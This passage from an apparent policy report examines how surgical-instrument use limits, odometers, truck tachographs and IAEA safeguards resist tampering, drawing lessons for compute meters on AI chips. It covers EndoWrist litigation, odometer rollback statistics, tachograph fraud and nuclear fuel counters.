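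On August 13, 2026, the Ninth Circuit ruled that the instruction was wrong. The additional points matter when the seller has real competition for its main product, because a hospital that knows the instruments expire after ten uses can then buy a different robot. The risk of losing that sale restrains the seller. SIS's expert had put Intuitive's share of the relevant robot market at over 99%, so knowing about the limit would not have helped a hospital avoid it. Koh compared the case with a 1936 Supreme Court decision against IBM, which had leased its tabulating machines on the condition that customers use only IBM's cards.

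The appeals court reversed the judgment and sent the case back to the trial court. It did not decide whether Intuitive had broken the law or whether ten uses is a reasonable limit. Several outside groups had argued that Intuitive's controls protected patients and that the trial judge had wrongly restricted evidence about the FDA's approval process. The appeals court expressed no view on either argument because neither party had raised them.

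The judges considered whether SIS could have obtained Intuitive's approval. Intuitive pointed out that it had approved dozens of outside products and services, and that neither SIS nor Rebotix had answered its request for clinical proof that Rebotix's work was safe and effective. SIS replied that those products were things like detergents and instrument trays. Intuitive's president had also testified that the company had no established process for approving outside EndoWrist repairs before November 2022. The judges concluded only that a reasonable jury could find the approval process illusory. At this stage they had to read the evidence in the way most favorable to SIS, so their conclusion is weak evidence of which side was right.

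There appears to have been no further ruling in SIS's case by early December 2026. A separate lawsuit by hospitals has moved faster. The judge let it proceed on behalf of potentially thousands of buyers of EndoWrists and da Vinci service between May 2017 and the end of 2021, according to Law360 (2025). Law360's *Intuitive Surgical Strikes $450M Deal In Robot Antitrust Suit* reported that Intuitive agreed in October 2026 to settle the hospitals' suit for $450 million, subject to the judge's approval. The sum suggests that Intuitive took the risk of losing seriously, though a settlement does not establish that it did anything wrong.

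A dominant chipmaker that enforced a usage limit through its own contracts could face similar claims. Its defense would probably be stronger if a law required the limit and a public body set the number.

### Resets with the FDA's permission

While the lawsuits continued, the FDA began to permit resets. Iconocare's *Encore Medical Device Repair to Offer Reprocessed Da Vinci Instruments* (2022) announced clearance for used EndoWrist scissors. In November 2024 the FDA (2024) cleared a type of EndoWrist forceps that Rebotix had remanufactured for two older da Vinci models. Rebotix wrote in its summary of the application that it reset the counter "to permit an additional controlled set of uses".

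To get this clearance, a company must show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. Rebotix tested whether the forceps would last through the additional uses, and checked their electrical safety, the compatibility of their materials with the body, the cleaning instructions and cybersecurity. The FDA (2025) later cleared a second type of forceps from Rebotix. In March 2026 the FDA (2026) cleared another company, Restore Robotics, to sell two cautery instruments, which cut tissue with electric current. These fit the newer da Vinci X and Xi, and the proposed number of reuse cycles is ten, according to Innolitics (2026).

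A cleared reset therefore replaces one limit with another. The company that resets the counter also takes on duties to the FDA, such as reporting harmful incidents. SIS offered its service in 2019, three years before the earliest of these clearances.

FDA clearance does not by itself release a hospital from its contract. Restore Robotics states that Intuitive has agreed to let it remanufacture any EndoWrist covered by an FDA clearance. SIS argues that Intuitive gave permission to Rebotix and another company only years later, to settle antitrust suits they had brought.

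Accelerators might also need legitimate resets, for instance when an owner buys a new allowance. A compute meter could handle this by keeping two numbers, a remaining allowance that an authorized party can renew and a lifetime total that nobody can reset. A regulator who wants to know how much computation a chip has done needs only the lifetime total.

### Intuitive's later changes to the limit

Intuitive has also raised some of its own limits. In March 2026 it received FDA clearance for more uses of its six force-feedback instruments, which measure the force the surgeon applies to tissue. AlphaStreet's *Intuitive Surgical Inc ISRG Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) gives the new limits as 15 uses for five of the instruments and 10 for the sixth. Those five were previously limited to six uses, so their cost per use would fall by 60% if the price stayed the same.

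Intuitive Surgical plans to raise the use limits on some of its ordinary EndoWrists in the first half of 2027. In *Intuitive Announces Innovations to Advance Quintuple Aim* (2026), the company attributes the increase to years of investment, better design and rigorous testing. If that is right, the higher limits do not prove that the older instruments would have lasted longer than ten uses.

Intuitive's choice of instruments is easier to explain on commercial grounds. On the earnings call that Benzinga transcribed, chief financial officer Jamie Samath said the lower cost was aimed at common operations for benign conditions, where Intuitive sees room to grow. The program excludes stapling and energy products, and Intuitive had not yet settled the prices at the time of the call. Testing may determine how high a limit can safely go, but Intuitive also uses the limit to set what a hospital pays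 per operation.

Intuitive is also developing much stronger encryption for its instruments. It presents this as a response to hospitals' cybersecurity concerns, but the encryption would probably also make unauthorized resets harder. As long as a reset costs less than a new instrument, a manufacturer that relies on a lock-out will have to keep improving it.

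## Car odometers and rollback fraud

A lower odometer reading raises a used car's price, so the seller, who holds the car and can alter the odometer, gains from an undercount and the buyer overpays. This is a harder case than the inhaler or the surgical instrument, because the buyer was not there when the car was used and usually knows only what the display and the paperwork show.

*The Incidence Rate of Odometer Fraud* (2002), a study by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, describes the typical culprit in the United States as a middleman. He buys a two- or three-year-old fleet car with high mileage, rolls the odometer back to an average or low figure, cleans the car and sells it to an unsuspecting dealer. The odometer of one Buick in the study read 42,085 miles when the car sold at auction in May 1996 and 12,086 when New Mexico registered it 24 days later. The difference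 in value was $1,150, according to price guides.

Drivers who lease a car also have a motive to roll back the odometer, because they pay a penalty for excess mileage. The trade magazine Automotive Fleet described some who preferred to pay $50 to have the odometer "repaired".

### The 2002 study

Congress banned odometer tampering in 1972. The Truth in Mileage Act of 1986 required sellers to state the mileage on the car's title, the document that proves ownership. In 1993 Congress asked for a national assessment of the fraud that remained.

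NHTSA took a random sample of 10,000 registered cars, vans, pickups and SUVs, none more than 11 years old. It looked up their histories in the database of Carfax, which collects odometer readings from title transfers, auctions and some state inspections. Carfax had histories for 9,836 of the vehicles and flagged 165 because a later reading was lower than an earlier one.

A four-person NHTSA panel reviewed these cases and rejected 97 of them. Some older odometers had only five digits and had rolled over to zero at 100,000 miles. Other readings contained clerical errors, such as a missing digit. The panel kept 68 cases and classified 37 as likely fraud and 31 as possible fraud.

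The database could reveal a rollback only if it already held a higher reading, so NHTSA also had to estimate how many rollbacks it had missed. Carfax had records for 6,692 of the vehicles in NHTSA investigators' file of proven rollbacks but had flagged only 2,780 of them, or 42%. NHTSA estimated the missing share for each vehicle age and calendar year and used those estimates to scale the 68 cases up to 170.5.

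It then calculated a rollback rate for each year of a vehicle's life, allowing for vehicles scrapped early. The estimated chance of a rollback in a vehicle's first 11 years was 3.47%, with 90% confidence bounds of 2.68% and 4.26%. Applied to all vehicles registered in 2000, the rates gave about 452,000 rollbacks a year.

NHTSA put the average overpayment at $2,336 per case, or about $1.06 billion a year. Its initial estimate, based on price guides, was $1,262 per case. In 924 proven cases with known prices, the actual price difference was 1.67 times the guide-based estimate, perhaps because the fraudsters had also made the cars look newer. Multiplying $1,262 by 1.67 gives about $2,100. The published average is higher because NHTSA based the yearly total on new-car sales and then divided it by the 452,000 cases. The fraudster's profit is somewhat smaller than the buyer's loss because the fraudster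 has to pay for new carpets and cleaning.

The confidence bounds account for sampling error but not for uncertainty in the study's assumptions. Nearly half of the 68 cases were only possible fraud. The scaling also assumes that ordinary rollbacks go undetected in the database about as often as the ones NHTSA proved, but NHTSA's investigators concentrated on fleet vehicles.

### Recent estimates and digital odometers

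The study describes cars of the 1990s, but NHTSA still quotes its figure of more than 450,000 a year. In 2025, Carfax estimated that 2.45 million cars on American roads probably had a rolled-back odometer, 14% more than a year earlier, according to Claims Journal's *Odometer Fraud Sees 14% Jump in the Past Year*. The average loss in value was around $3,300.

Carfax counts all the altered cars still in use, while NHTSA counted the new cases in one year. The two figures would agree if an altered car stayed on the road for five or six years. Carfax sells vehicle history reports, so it has a commercial interest in making the problem look large. It points out that mileage is now recorded more often, so better detection may explain part of the increase.

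Faisal Hasan, a Carfax vice president, says tampering became more common as digital odometers replaced mechanical ones, because inexpensive tools are widely available. NHTSA says digital tampering is also harder to detect because digital odometers have no visible moving parts. The change therefore seems to have removed some tamper evidence without adding enough tamper resistance. Storing a compute meter's total electronically would not, by itself, protect it from tampering.

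Digital electronics do help the buyer in one way, because a connected car can automatically send its mileage to the manufacturer. A seller who later rolls back the display cannot change the manufacturer's record.

### The chance of a conviction

NHTSA had four field investigators in 2002, each responsible for about a quarter of the country. According to the study's summary, their cases led to 138 convicted defendants in 11 years. At 452,000 rollbacks a year, that is one conviction for about 36,000 rollbacks:

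452,000 × 11 ÷ 138 ≈ 36,000

The study's own table covers the twelve years from 1990 to 2001, which would make the odds one in 39,000. At odds of one in 36,000, if every fraudster altered a single car and gained $2,336, a fine would have to be about $84 million to cancel the expected profit.

This calculation understates the risk, because one defendant may alter many cars. NHTSA's substantiated cases over the twelve years involved 12,806 vehicles, or 92 per convicted defendant. On that basis, about one rollback in 420 was part of a substantiated federal case.

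The federal figures also leave out state prosecutions. In a 1997 survey, 63% of the states that responded knew of an odometer investigation in the previous year. One state reported large investigations covering 500 to 700 vehicles a year, compared with an average of about 1,070 in the substantiated federal cases.

Even at odds of one in 420, the financial deterrent is weak. The penalty would have to be about $1 million per car to deter fraud, but fines and restitution averaged about $35,000 per defendant, or less than $400 per car. Prison sentences of two to six years probably worried professionals more. On its later web page *Odometer Fraud*, NHTSA called prosecutions with stiff sentences the most effective deterrent, though it also reported that fraud had increased between 2002 and 2005. The Department of Justice took only cases with at least 100 vehicles or a pattern of fraud, so it was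 very unlikely to prosecute a private seller who altered one car.

NHTSA had more success in making other businesses careful. It writes to the buyers it identifies as victims, and they usually go back to the dealer. After one investigation in New Jersey and Pennsylvania, the auction that had sold the cars paid 398 buyers a total of $1.4 million, or about $3,500 each, although it had not altered any odometers. Payments like these give auctions and dealers a good reason to check a car's history before selling it.

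A regulator enforcing a compute threshold would have a better chance of catching tampering than NHTSA has with odometers. Few companies can afford a training run of 10^25 FLOP, so the regulator could probably inspect all of them.

### Readings recorded elsewhere

People usually discover a rollback because someone else wrote down an earlier reading. Registration offices record the mileage at a sale, and many garages and inspection stations record it when they service or inspect a car. If a later reading is lower, the odometer has probably been rolled back. This check works even if the odometer has no protection against tampering.

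NHTSA advises buyers to compare the odometer reading with maintenance and inspection records and to look for physical signs of use, such as worn pedals. A car that shows 20,000 miles or less should still have its original tires.

Two studies described in NHTSA's 2002 report suggest that an official record of mileage greatly reduces odometer rollback. In 1985 the Illinois attorney general's office traced cars sold by a large leasing company and found that 49.8% later had a lower reading. In 1992 Pennsylvania's attorney general traced cars from a leasing company in the Illinois study through the same 23 states and found that 3.91% had a lower reading. Both studies compared the leasing company's own figures with later state records, so altering the title would not have hidden a rollback. The Pennsylvania study attributed the drop to the Truth in Mileage Act and an increase in prosecutions, but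 a comparison of two years cannot separate their effects.

Mileage records reveal a rollback only if someone compares them. In NHTSA's 1997 survey, only four of 48 jurisdictions did all three things the agency asked about: routinely verifying the mileage on title applications, sending an alert when it was lower than a previous reading, and collecting readings between sales. On average, about 9% of people applying for a title asked for a history check, even though it cost less than $5.

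### Belgium's Car-Pass register

In Belgium, whenever garages, body shops, tire companies and inspection stations work on a car, they must report its odometer reading to Car-Pass, a nonprofit. Manufacturers must also report the mileage of connected cars. Anyone who sells a used car, including a private owner, must give the buyer a document listing the readings. A buyer who doesn't receive it can cancel the sale and get a full refund.

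Car-Pass' *Annual Report* for 2025 counts 23 million new readings from 14,597 companies. Inspection stations supplied 28% of the readings, and 1.6 million connected cars supplied 22%. Since the system began, new fraud cases have fallen from over 60,000 a year to 1,466. Car-Pass found a rollback in 0.12% of domestic sales and 0.50% of imports. It had earlier readings for only a little more than half of the imported cars, so the true import rate could be close to 1% if rollbacks were equally common among the rest. The remaining rollbacks are large, averaging 79,379 km.

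The improvement came in the first decade. Car-Pass recorded 1,239 cases in 2014 and 1,197 in 2015, according to The Brussels Times' *Speedometer fraud almost almost entirely vanishes in Belgium*. The recent counts are higher, at 1,640 in 2023 and 1,411 in 2024 (The Brussels Times' *Car-Pass posts another record year* (2025)).

The size of the fall is uncertain. The figure of 60,000 must be an estimate, because the register did not yet exist, and the recent figures count only the rollbacks that the register reveals. Companies that sell car checks report much more fraud. carVertical found rollbacks in 2.1% of the Belgian cars it checked, according to *Belgium keeps 8th spot in Europe's used car market transparency index*, a promoted article in The Brussels Times. Car-Pass found them in 0.17% of the cars for which it issued a document. carVertical's customers may mostly check cars they already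 suspect. The company also benefits from alarming results, while Car-Pass benefits from showing that its system works.

The evidence from Dutch imports is more convincing. When Car-Pass began exchanging readings with the RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, it found that cars from the Netherlands accounted for 38% of all the fraud it detected. Fraud with Dutch cars then fell by 58% in two years, according to Chini's *More fraud with secondhand cars in Belgium*. Car-Pass' *Exchange of odometer readings between EU member states urgently needed* later put the fall at 90% in a few years. Fraudsters apparently stopped altering these cars' odometers once Car-Pass could check the Dutch readings.

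### The European Union's plan

In April 2025 the European Commission proposed a similar system for every member state. Inspectors and professional repairers would have to record the mileage each time they saw a car, and manufacturers would report the mileage of connected cars every three months. *Europe agrees to adopt Belgian Car-Pass system to combat odometer fraud* (newmobility.news, 2025) puts the damage from odometer fraud in the EU at €5.6 billion to €9.6 billion a year.

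Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states reached a provisional agreement on December 2, 2026 (Council of the EU, *Roadworthiness package*, 2026). National databases must store odometer readings from periodic inspections, and buyers can request a car's history. Member states must also find other ways to collect readings, including by letting repairers contribute them (The Brussels Times, *EU eyes tighter controls on odometer fraud and modern car systems inspections*, 2026). The repairer provision appears weaker than the Belgian rule, which requires garages to report readings.

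Manufacturers will have to report the mileage of connected cars regularly, according to IT之家's *欧盟拟出台新规整治调表二手车，车辆里程数据将实现全链条可查* (2026), a Chinese summary of German reporting. The Parliament and the Council must still formally adopt the deal. Member states then have three years to put it into national law, so some of the new databases may not be ready until about 2030.

### Rollbacks that the records miss

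Comparing odometer readings catches a rollback only if the new reading is lower than the last recorded one. Suppose an inspector records 40,000 km and the car then travels another 50,000 km. If the owner rolls the odometer back from 90,000 km to 50,000 km before selling the car, the record still rises and looks normal, although 40,000 km are missing.

More frequent readings limit how many miles an owner can hide. American vehicles travelled an average of 12,226 miles a year in the data NHTSA used. With annual readings, the owner of an average car could hide at most about 12,200 miles, and with quarterly readings about 3,100. The 2002 study's figures imply a gain of roughly five cents for each mile removed, so the owner could gain at most about $610 with annual readings and $150 with quarterly ones. NHTSA recommended annual readings to make rollbacks less profitable.

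Fraudsters may already have adapted to odometer records. In NHTSA's study, Carfax flagged a smaller share of the proven rollbacks in the later years. The agency suggested that more fraudsters were altering the title or rolling the odometer back only to a reading above the last recorded one.

These limits also depend on the owner tampering only once. That is a reasonable assumption for cars, because Car-Pass finds that most rollbacks happen just before a sale. But an owner who altered the odometer before every reading could hide some of the mileage each time while the recorded total kept rising. A data-center operator who wanted to stay under a compute threshold would have a motive to do the same from the first day of training. The meter's past readings would then already be too low, so a regulator would need to compare the meter with something the operator does not control, such as a utility's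 record of the electricity used.

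## Tachographs in trucks

A tachograph is a sealed recorder in a truck or bus that stores when the vehicle moved, how fast it went and who was driving. European Union law limits how long professional drivers may drive, and inspectors read the tachograph to check whether a driver has kept to the limit. The tachograph is closer in purpose to a meter for a compute threshold than the other older usage counters are, because inspectors can use its readings to prove that the company holding it broke the law.

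The European Commission's *Social rules in road transport* (2024) summarizes the limits. A driver may drive nine hours a day, or ten hours twice a week, up to 56 hours in one week and 90 in any two consecutive weeks. After four and a half hours of driving, the driver must have taken breaks totaling 45 minutes. The rules apply to trucks over 3.5 tonnes and to buses. Since July 1, 2026, they have also covered vans over 2.5 tonnes in international transport, according to the European Labour Authority, an EU agency that supports joint inspections.

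Companies break the limits to save money. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment on measures enhancing the effectiveness and efficiency of the tachograph* (2011) put staff costs at 30% to 40% of a haulage company's operating costs. A driver who drives two extra hours at 80 km/h gets 160 km further that day, and the company can undercut competitors who obey the rules. Drivers and other road users bear the risk. In a study the Commission cites, fatigue was the main cause of 6% of truck accidents, and 37% of those were fatal.

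About 600,000 haulage companies operated in the EU in 2011, most of them with fewer than ten employees. Inspectors can't visit them all regularly.

### From the gearbox to a signed file

Trucks registered before May 2006 could use an analogue tachograph, which marks the driver's activities on a waxed paper disc. Newer trucks have a digital one. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 165/2014* (2014) sets out how it must work.

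A motion sensor on the gearbox sends an encrypted signal to the recorder in the cab. A workshop pairs the two devices cryptographically, so the recorder accepts signals only from its own sensor. The recorder adds the time and the driver's identity and stores the result.

A tachograph records driving automatically, but the driver has to enter whether the remaining time was rest or other work. Drivers often record unloading as rest, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2024). A compute meter could have the same weakness if it counted operations automatically but relied on the developer to label them as training or inference.

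Everyone who deals with the tachograph needs a smart card, and each type of card gives different powers:

- A driver card identifies one driver and stores that driver's activities. It is valid for up to five years, and nobody may hold more than one.
- A company card lets the haulage company read and download its own data.
- A workshop card lets an approved workshop activate and calibrate the tachograph. It is valid for up to one year.
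- A control card lets an inspector read the data in the recorder and on the driver card.

The company can therefore read the record but has no authority to recalibrate the device. Every download has a digital signature, so an inspector can check that the file came from that tachograph and that nobody has changed it since.

The workshop also seals the tachograph and any connection that someone might tamper with, including the one between the sensor and the gearbox. Each workshop puts its own registered mark on its seals. A mechanic who has to break a seal to repair the truck must leave a written statement of when and why, and an approved workshop must replace the seal within seven days.

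At least every two years, an approved workshop inspects the tachograph and its seals and looks for traces of manipulation devices. It also checks the tires, because the tachograph calculates distance from rotation, and a wrong tire size makes every distance wrong by the same percentage.

The digital tachograph has all five parts of a trustworthy meter, but its security standard is fairly modest. An independent body tests whether people with publicly available knowledge could exploit known vulnerabilities. That test is reasonable for a device in a haulage company's truck, but it would give little assurance against a state with its own semiconductor laboratory.

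### Sensor, recorder and identity

The European Commission's 2011 assessment calls the digital tachograph "tamper-proof" but also includes several pages on tampering. The methods target the sensor, the recorder or the driver's identity.

Tampering with the sensor falsifies the signal before it reaches the recorder, which then stores and signs the false reading as it would a true one. Two European networks of traffic police and road inspectors told the Commission that such fraud accounted for around 30% of tachograph offences, but the Commission had no statistics to check this estimate.

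Cryptography helps most against attacks on the recorder, which would change stored data, but its protection weakens with age. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, found that the law prescribed particular security mechanisms and did not provide a way to update them as methods of breaking them improved. If a secret key leaks, inspectors can no longer trust the data it certifies. An accelerator with keys fused in at the factory would have the same problem if it stayed in use long enough.

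Fraud with driver cards was more common than fraud at the sensor. The same police and inspection networks put it at about 40% of all tachograph fraud. Some drivers borrowed a card, and others obtained more than one by making false declarations. The tachograph may then record the truck's movements accurately but split one overworked driver's hours between two names.

EU countries try to prevent duplicate cards by exchanging information about who already has one. In 2011, Portugal and Denmark were not yet connected to the exchange system, and Lithuania answered fewer than 70% of requests. The 2014 regulation requires every country to check electronically before it issues a card, but this does not stop a driver from borrowing someone else's. Transport Online's *Ernstige tachograaffraude bij transportcontrole Den Haag* (2026) reported that inspectors in The Hague caught a driver using another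 person's card in October 2026.

A developer could similarly attribute parts of one training run to several customers or models. Each part could then stay below the compute threshold, even if every chip had counted correctly. Protecting the link between the operations and the model may therefore matter as much as protecting the count.

### How often inspectors find manipulation

Available rates of tachograph misuse or manipulation range from about one truck in 800 to one in five, mostly because they measure different things. In 2007 and 2008, EU countries found around 300,000 offences involving recording equipment in nine million roadside checks. The European Commission described this as 3% of trucks misusing or manipulating tachographs. British authorities reported fraud or manipulation in 10% to 20% of their checks.

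More recent figures also count offences rather than trucks. The European Commission reports that inspectors checked 3.56 million vehicles at the roadside in 2021 and 2022 and found about 1.53 million offences of all kinds. Misuse and manipulation made up 6% of these, roughly 92,000, or 2.6 for every 100 vehicles checked. The share of vehicles involved must be smaller if some had several such offences.

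Police campaigns that count only manipulation report much lower rates. In *120.000 Violations Marked At*, ROADPOL, the European network of traffic police, reports 545 manipulated digital tachographs from two summer campaigns. Officers inspected 427,105 trucks, according to the transport news site trans.info. Because the 545 cases include buses, the rate found among trucks was at most 0.13%.

Headlines can blur these differences. trans.info's *Roadpol* reported that around 6% of truck drivers either broke the rest rules or cheated with the tachograph, but this combined figure doesn't show how many cheated.

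Who gets stopped matters as well. EU countries rate haulage companies by risk, and inspectors may concentrate on the worst. Suppose that 1% of trucks have a manipulated tachograph and that inspectors are ten times as likely to stop one of these as an honest truck. The rate among the trucks they stop would be

(10 × 1%) ÷ (10 × 1% + 99%) ≈ 9%

The British figure of 10% to 20% is therefore compatible with a much lower rate on the road. The Commission warned against applying the results of targeted checks to all trucks and assumed instead that 2% of the fleet broke the tachograph rules. It put this at 45,000 vehicles, but in the same calculation it equated 5% of the fleet with 180,000 vehicles, so 2% would be 72,000.

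ROADPOL's low rate isn't a reliable estimate for the whole fleet either. Nothing indicates that its officers chose trucks at random, and a roadside inspection can easily miss a hidden device. The Commission noted that sensors are hard to reach at the roadside but workshops can inspect them. No published rate appears to be based on thorough examinations of randomly chosen trucks. A compute regulator could avoid this gap by choosing some inspections at random from the start.

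### A second source of motion

The EU introduced the smart tachograph to deal with false sensor signals, which stronger encryption would not have solved. The smart tachograph also receives satellite positions and can use them as a second source of motion data. If the satellite positions show the truck moving while the gearbox sensor shows it standing still, the tachograph can record a conflict.

Such a conflict justifies a closer look but does not prove fraud. A truck on a ferry, for instance, moves without turning its wheels. The satellite receiver is also on the truck, where the company could try to interfere with it. The European Commission's *TRACE II Tachograph Enforcement Guidance* (2023), written for inspectors, lists a service of Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, that authenticates navigation messages. Authentication makes a false position harder to pass off as real,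 but someone may still have to examine the truck.

The tachograph permanently stores the truck's position only at the start and end of the working day and after every three hours of accumulated driving. The second version also stores it at border crossings and when the truck loads or unloads. Inspectors can compare these positions with the claimed hours. For example, a truck recorded as resting all night should not be 500 km away in the morning. The tachograph deletes the other positions once it has used them to check the sensor, which protects the driver's privacy.

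A signed reading from an accelerator would have the same limitation as a signed tachograph file. It could prove which chip produced the number and that nobody had altered it afterward, but not that the chip had counted every operation. To check that, a regulator would need a separate measurement and the right to inspect the chip when the two readings differed.

### Choosing which trucks to stop

Inspectors can read part of a smart tachograph's data by short-range radio while the truck drives past. This data covers attempted security breaches, sensor faults, power interruptions, motion conflicts and driving without a valid card. First-generation devices send 19 items and second-generation ones send 25, according to trans.info. The newer devices also report whether the driver is over the daily or weekly driving limit.

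Under the technical rules in the Government of Gibraltar's *Remote Communication Function*, remote reading serves only to choose trucks for closer inspection. The 2014 regulation forbids automatic fines based on remote readings. Authorities must delete the data within three hours unless it suggests possible manipulation or misuse. These limits are sensible because a sensor fault may have an innocent cause, and they would suit a compute meter for the same reason. A regulator could treat an odd reading as grounds for a visit and wait to decide on any penalty until an inspector had found the cause.

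Inspectors have already used remote readers to preselect trucks during joint inspections, according to the European Labour Authority. In Slovenia, a reader identified a driver who had exceeded the daily limit, trans.info reports. German officers found a complex manipulation device during a roadside check, banned the vehicle from the road and collected a €30,000 deposit.

Remote reading can flag only what the tachograph has detected. Inspectors who stopped only flagged trucks would keep missing the most skilled cheats, whose manipulation leaves no trace in the data. The regulation allows random checks to continue alongside the remote ones.

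Inspectors also check records at haulage companies. In 2021 and 2022, they found 3.81 offences per 100 working days checked there and 2.11 at the roadside. The European Commission concluded that company visits are more efficient, though the comparison is imperfect if inspectors mainly visit companies they already suspect.

### Retrofitting and its results

New trucks have needed a smart tachograph since June 15, 2019, and the second version since August 21, 2023. Trucks that operate outside the country where they are registered also had to replace analogue and early digital tachographs by December 2024 and the first smart version by August 2025, according to Pulse-Z's *A Key Part of the EU Mobility Package*. This rule doesn't require retrofitting older trucks that never leave their own country.

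International trucks therefore got the stronger device more than ten years after the 2014 regulation. Inspectors in every EU country were also supposed to have remote readers by August 19, 2024, but trans.info reported that some countries did not have them. The number of officers trained to analyze digital tachographs had fallen too, from 20,058 in 2019–2020 to 17,081 in 2021–2022. A law that required compute meters only in new accelerators would leave a similar gap, and operators could avoid the meter by continuing to use old chips.

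There appears to be no published evidence yet that smart tachographs have reduced fraud. Only 2% of the vehicles checked at the roadside in 2021 and 2022 had one, so the European Commission's figures for those years can't show an effect. Between 2019–2020 and 2021–2022, misuse and manipulation rose from 4% to 6% of roadside offences, and from about 1.3 to 2.6 offences per 100 vehicles checked. This may be because inspectors became better at finding manipulation or choosing which trucks to stop.

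Fraud continues. Spanish police arrested two truck drivers in November 2026 on suspicion of falsifying records, according to The Leader's *Two drivers arrested over tampered tachograph on AP-7 near Cartagena* (2026). The same month, Danish police fined the driver of a German-registered truck about €14,500 for having an illegal tachograph and making sixteen trips without inserting a driver card, according to Transport Online's *Illegale tachograaf en zestien ritten zonder chauffeurskaart kosten chauffeur 14.500 euro* (2026).

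Later statistics may also be hard to interpret, because better detection could raise the number of recorded offences, as it could with Carfax's count of altered odometers.

### Approved workshops

A dishonest workshop can defeat much of this protection, because it installs the seals, calibrates the device and certifies the work. When countries approved workshops for digital tachographs, they chose mainly from those that already serviced analogue ones. They tried to exclude workshops involved in fraud, an estimated 30% of the total, according to the European Commission's 2011 assessment.

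Haulage companies hire the workshops that inspect their tachographs. A workshop that reports too many problems may lose a customer, and some haulage companies owned their own workshops. The Commission considered this a particular concern in Germany.

Poor seals made dishonest work harder to detect. Europe had no minimum standard for seals, and some were fragile or easy to forge. Many inspectors didn't know that some parts needed no seal, so these parts were reportedly sometimes sealed anyway to avoid a fine, which made real tampering harder to recognize.

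The 2014 regulation requires countries to guard against conflicts of interest between workshops and haulage companies. Countries must audit each workshop's procedures every two years, but they can do so without visiting. They must also make unannounced technical audits of at least 10% of workshops a year, and at that minimum an average workshop would get one every ten years.

Ordinary audits rarely catch fraud, because a workshop can keep its paperwork in order while calibrating a tachograph falsely. In the Netherlands, the nearest inspector visits the workshop immediately after some randomly chosen calibrations and has them repeated. This check works better because the workshop does not know which jobs will be checked, and a false setting is still in place when the inspector arrives.

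Some of the technicians who repair and replace data center equipment would need authority to service compute meters. If the operator chose and paid those technicians, they would have the same conflict of interest as the tachograph workshops. A regulator could assign the technicians itself, or send a second technician to repeat a random sample of the work.

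## Seals and fuel counters in nuclear inspections

A haulage company that cheats with a tachograph answers to a government, but in nuclear inspections the holder is itself a government. It controls the site and can decide whether to let in inspectors from the verifier, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). A state that wanted a secret weapons stockpile would gain from an undercount of the nuclear material it produces or moves.

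By the end of June 2025, 191 states had agreements that allow IAEA inspections, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). The IAEA calls its system of accounts, instruments and visits "safeguards".

### How the IAEA checks a declaration

Each state keeps accounts of its nuclear material and declares them to the IAEA. Inspectors then visit and compare the accounts with what they find. NTI, an American nonprofit that works on nuclear threats, distinguishes routine inspections, which check the declarations, from special inspections, which the IAEA conducts when it considers a state's information inadequate. Inspectors also compare each facility with the design the state submitted, to confirm that nobody has misused the facility.

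These visits are fairly rare. The IAEA's *Nuclear Verification* reports that the agency spent 14,066 days in the field in 2022 and had 1,353 facilities and other locations to cover, or about ten days for each.

Inspectors rely on seals, cameras and unattended instruments between visits. If a seal is intact, an inspector knows that nobody has opened the container since the last visit and does not need to measure its contents again. Inspectors set cameras to take pictures often enough to capture at least two images of any moving item, which also show its direction. The IAEA has reported having more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals.

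### How much material and how soon

The IAEA has to decide how large a diversion it must be able to detect. Its unit is the significant quantity, the approximate amount of material from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be excluded. It also has to decide how quickly to detect a diversion, and for this it uses the conversion time, an estimate of how long a state with everything prepared would need to turn the material into metal parts for a weapon. The IAEA's 2022 glossary gives these values:

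| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg of plutonium | 7–10 days |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | 1–3 months |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

The inspection goal for a facility therefore has two components. For quantity, inspectors must be able to conclude that nobody diverted a significant quantity over the accounting period, even in many small amounts. For timeliness, they make periodic checks during the year for a sudden diversion of the same size. Plutonium metal needs more frequent checks than used fuel because a state could turn it into a weapon sooner.

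A compute threshold corresponds to a significant quantity, but AI law has no equivalent of the conversion time. The 29,000 H100s in the earlier example would pass the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about ten days. If the law only requires the developer to notify a regulator and assess risks, a reading that arrives a few months late is still useful. A treaty that banned training runs above a certain size would need readings every few days, because inspectors who came once a year would usually find the run already finished.

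### Counting fuel bundles

Most power reactors have to shut down before anyone can remove fuel, and outsiders can see the shutdown. But operators of CANDU reactors, a Canadian design, replace fuel while the reactor runs. Gao and Desta (2016), in *Enhancement of Safeguards Efficiency for CANDU Spent Fuel in Canada*, put the number of used fuel bundles at about 5,000 per reactor each year, or 14 a day. Used fuel contains plutonium, so the IAEA wants to know that every bundle leaving the reactor reaches the storage pool.

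The IAEA places counters along the route. The IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment*, a 2011 handbook, describes them:

- A core discharge monitor sits near the reactor core, where people cannot normally go. It measures neutrons and gamma rays continuously and detects each discharge of fuel.
- A bundle counter watches the path to the storage pool. Its gamma-ray detectors count the bundles and record their direction, even when two pass together, as they usually do.
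- A yes/no monitor covers openings that are not on the normal path and detects whether any used fuel left through them.

The inspector compares the summary file from the core discharge monitor with the operator's declaration and looks for unusual movements. A state that wanted to hide a bundle would have to leave it out of the declaration and defeat two counters in different places. The yes/no monitor is needed because even an accurate counter on the main path would miss fuel that leaves by another path.

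Counters that also show tampering are an old idea. *Performance of a Prototype Spent Fuel Bundle Counter for 600 MW CANDU* (Allen and Stirling, 1979) described a version with four Geiger counters and a microprocessor that turned their signals into a count. *Installation of an Irradiated Fuel Bundle Discharge Counter at Bruce NGS-B* (Ironside and Gordon, 1985) reported the IAEA's first retrofit at a station with several CANDU reactors. The original design had left no room for the IAEA's equipment, and the work involved the designers, contractors, manufacturers, utility and regulator. Discussing inspection needs early in the design process can avoid this problem, and the nuclear industry now calls this voluntary practice "safeguards by design" (Whitlock, 2024). Chipmakers would have even more reason to start early, because nobody can add a circuit to a finished chip.

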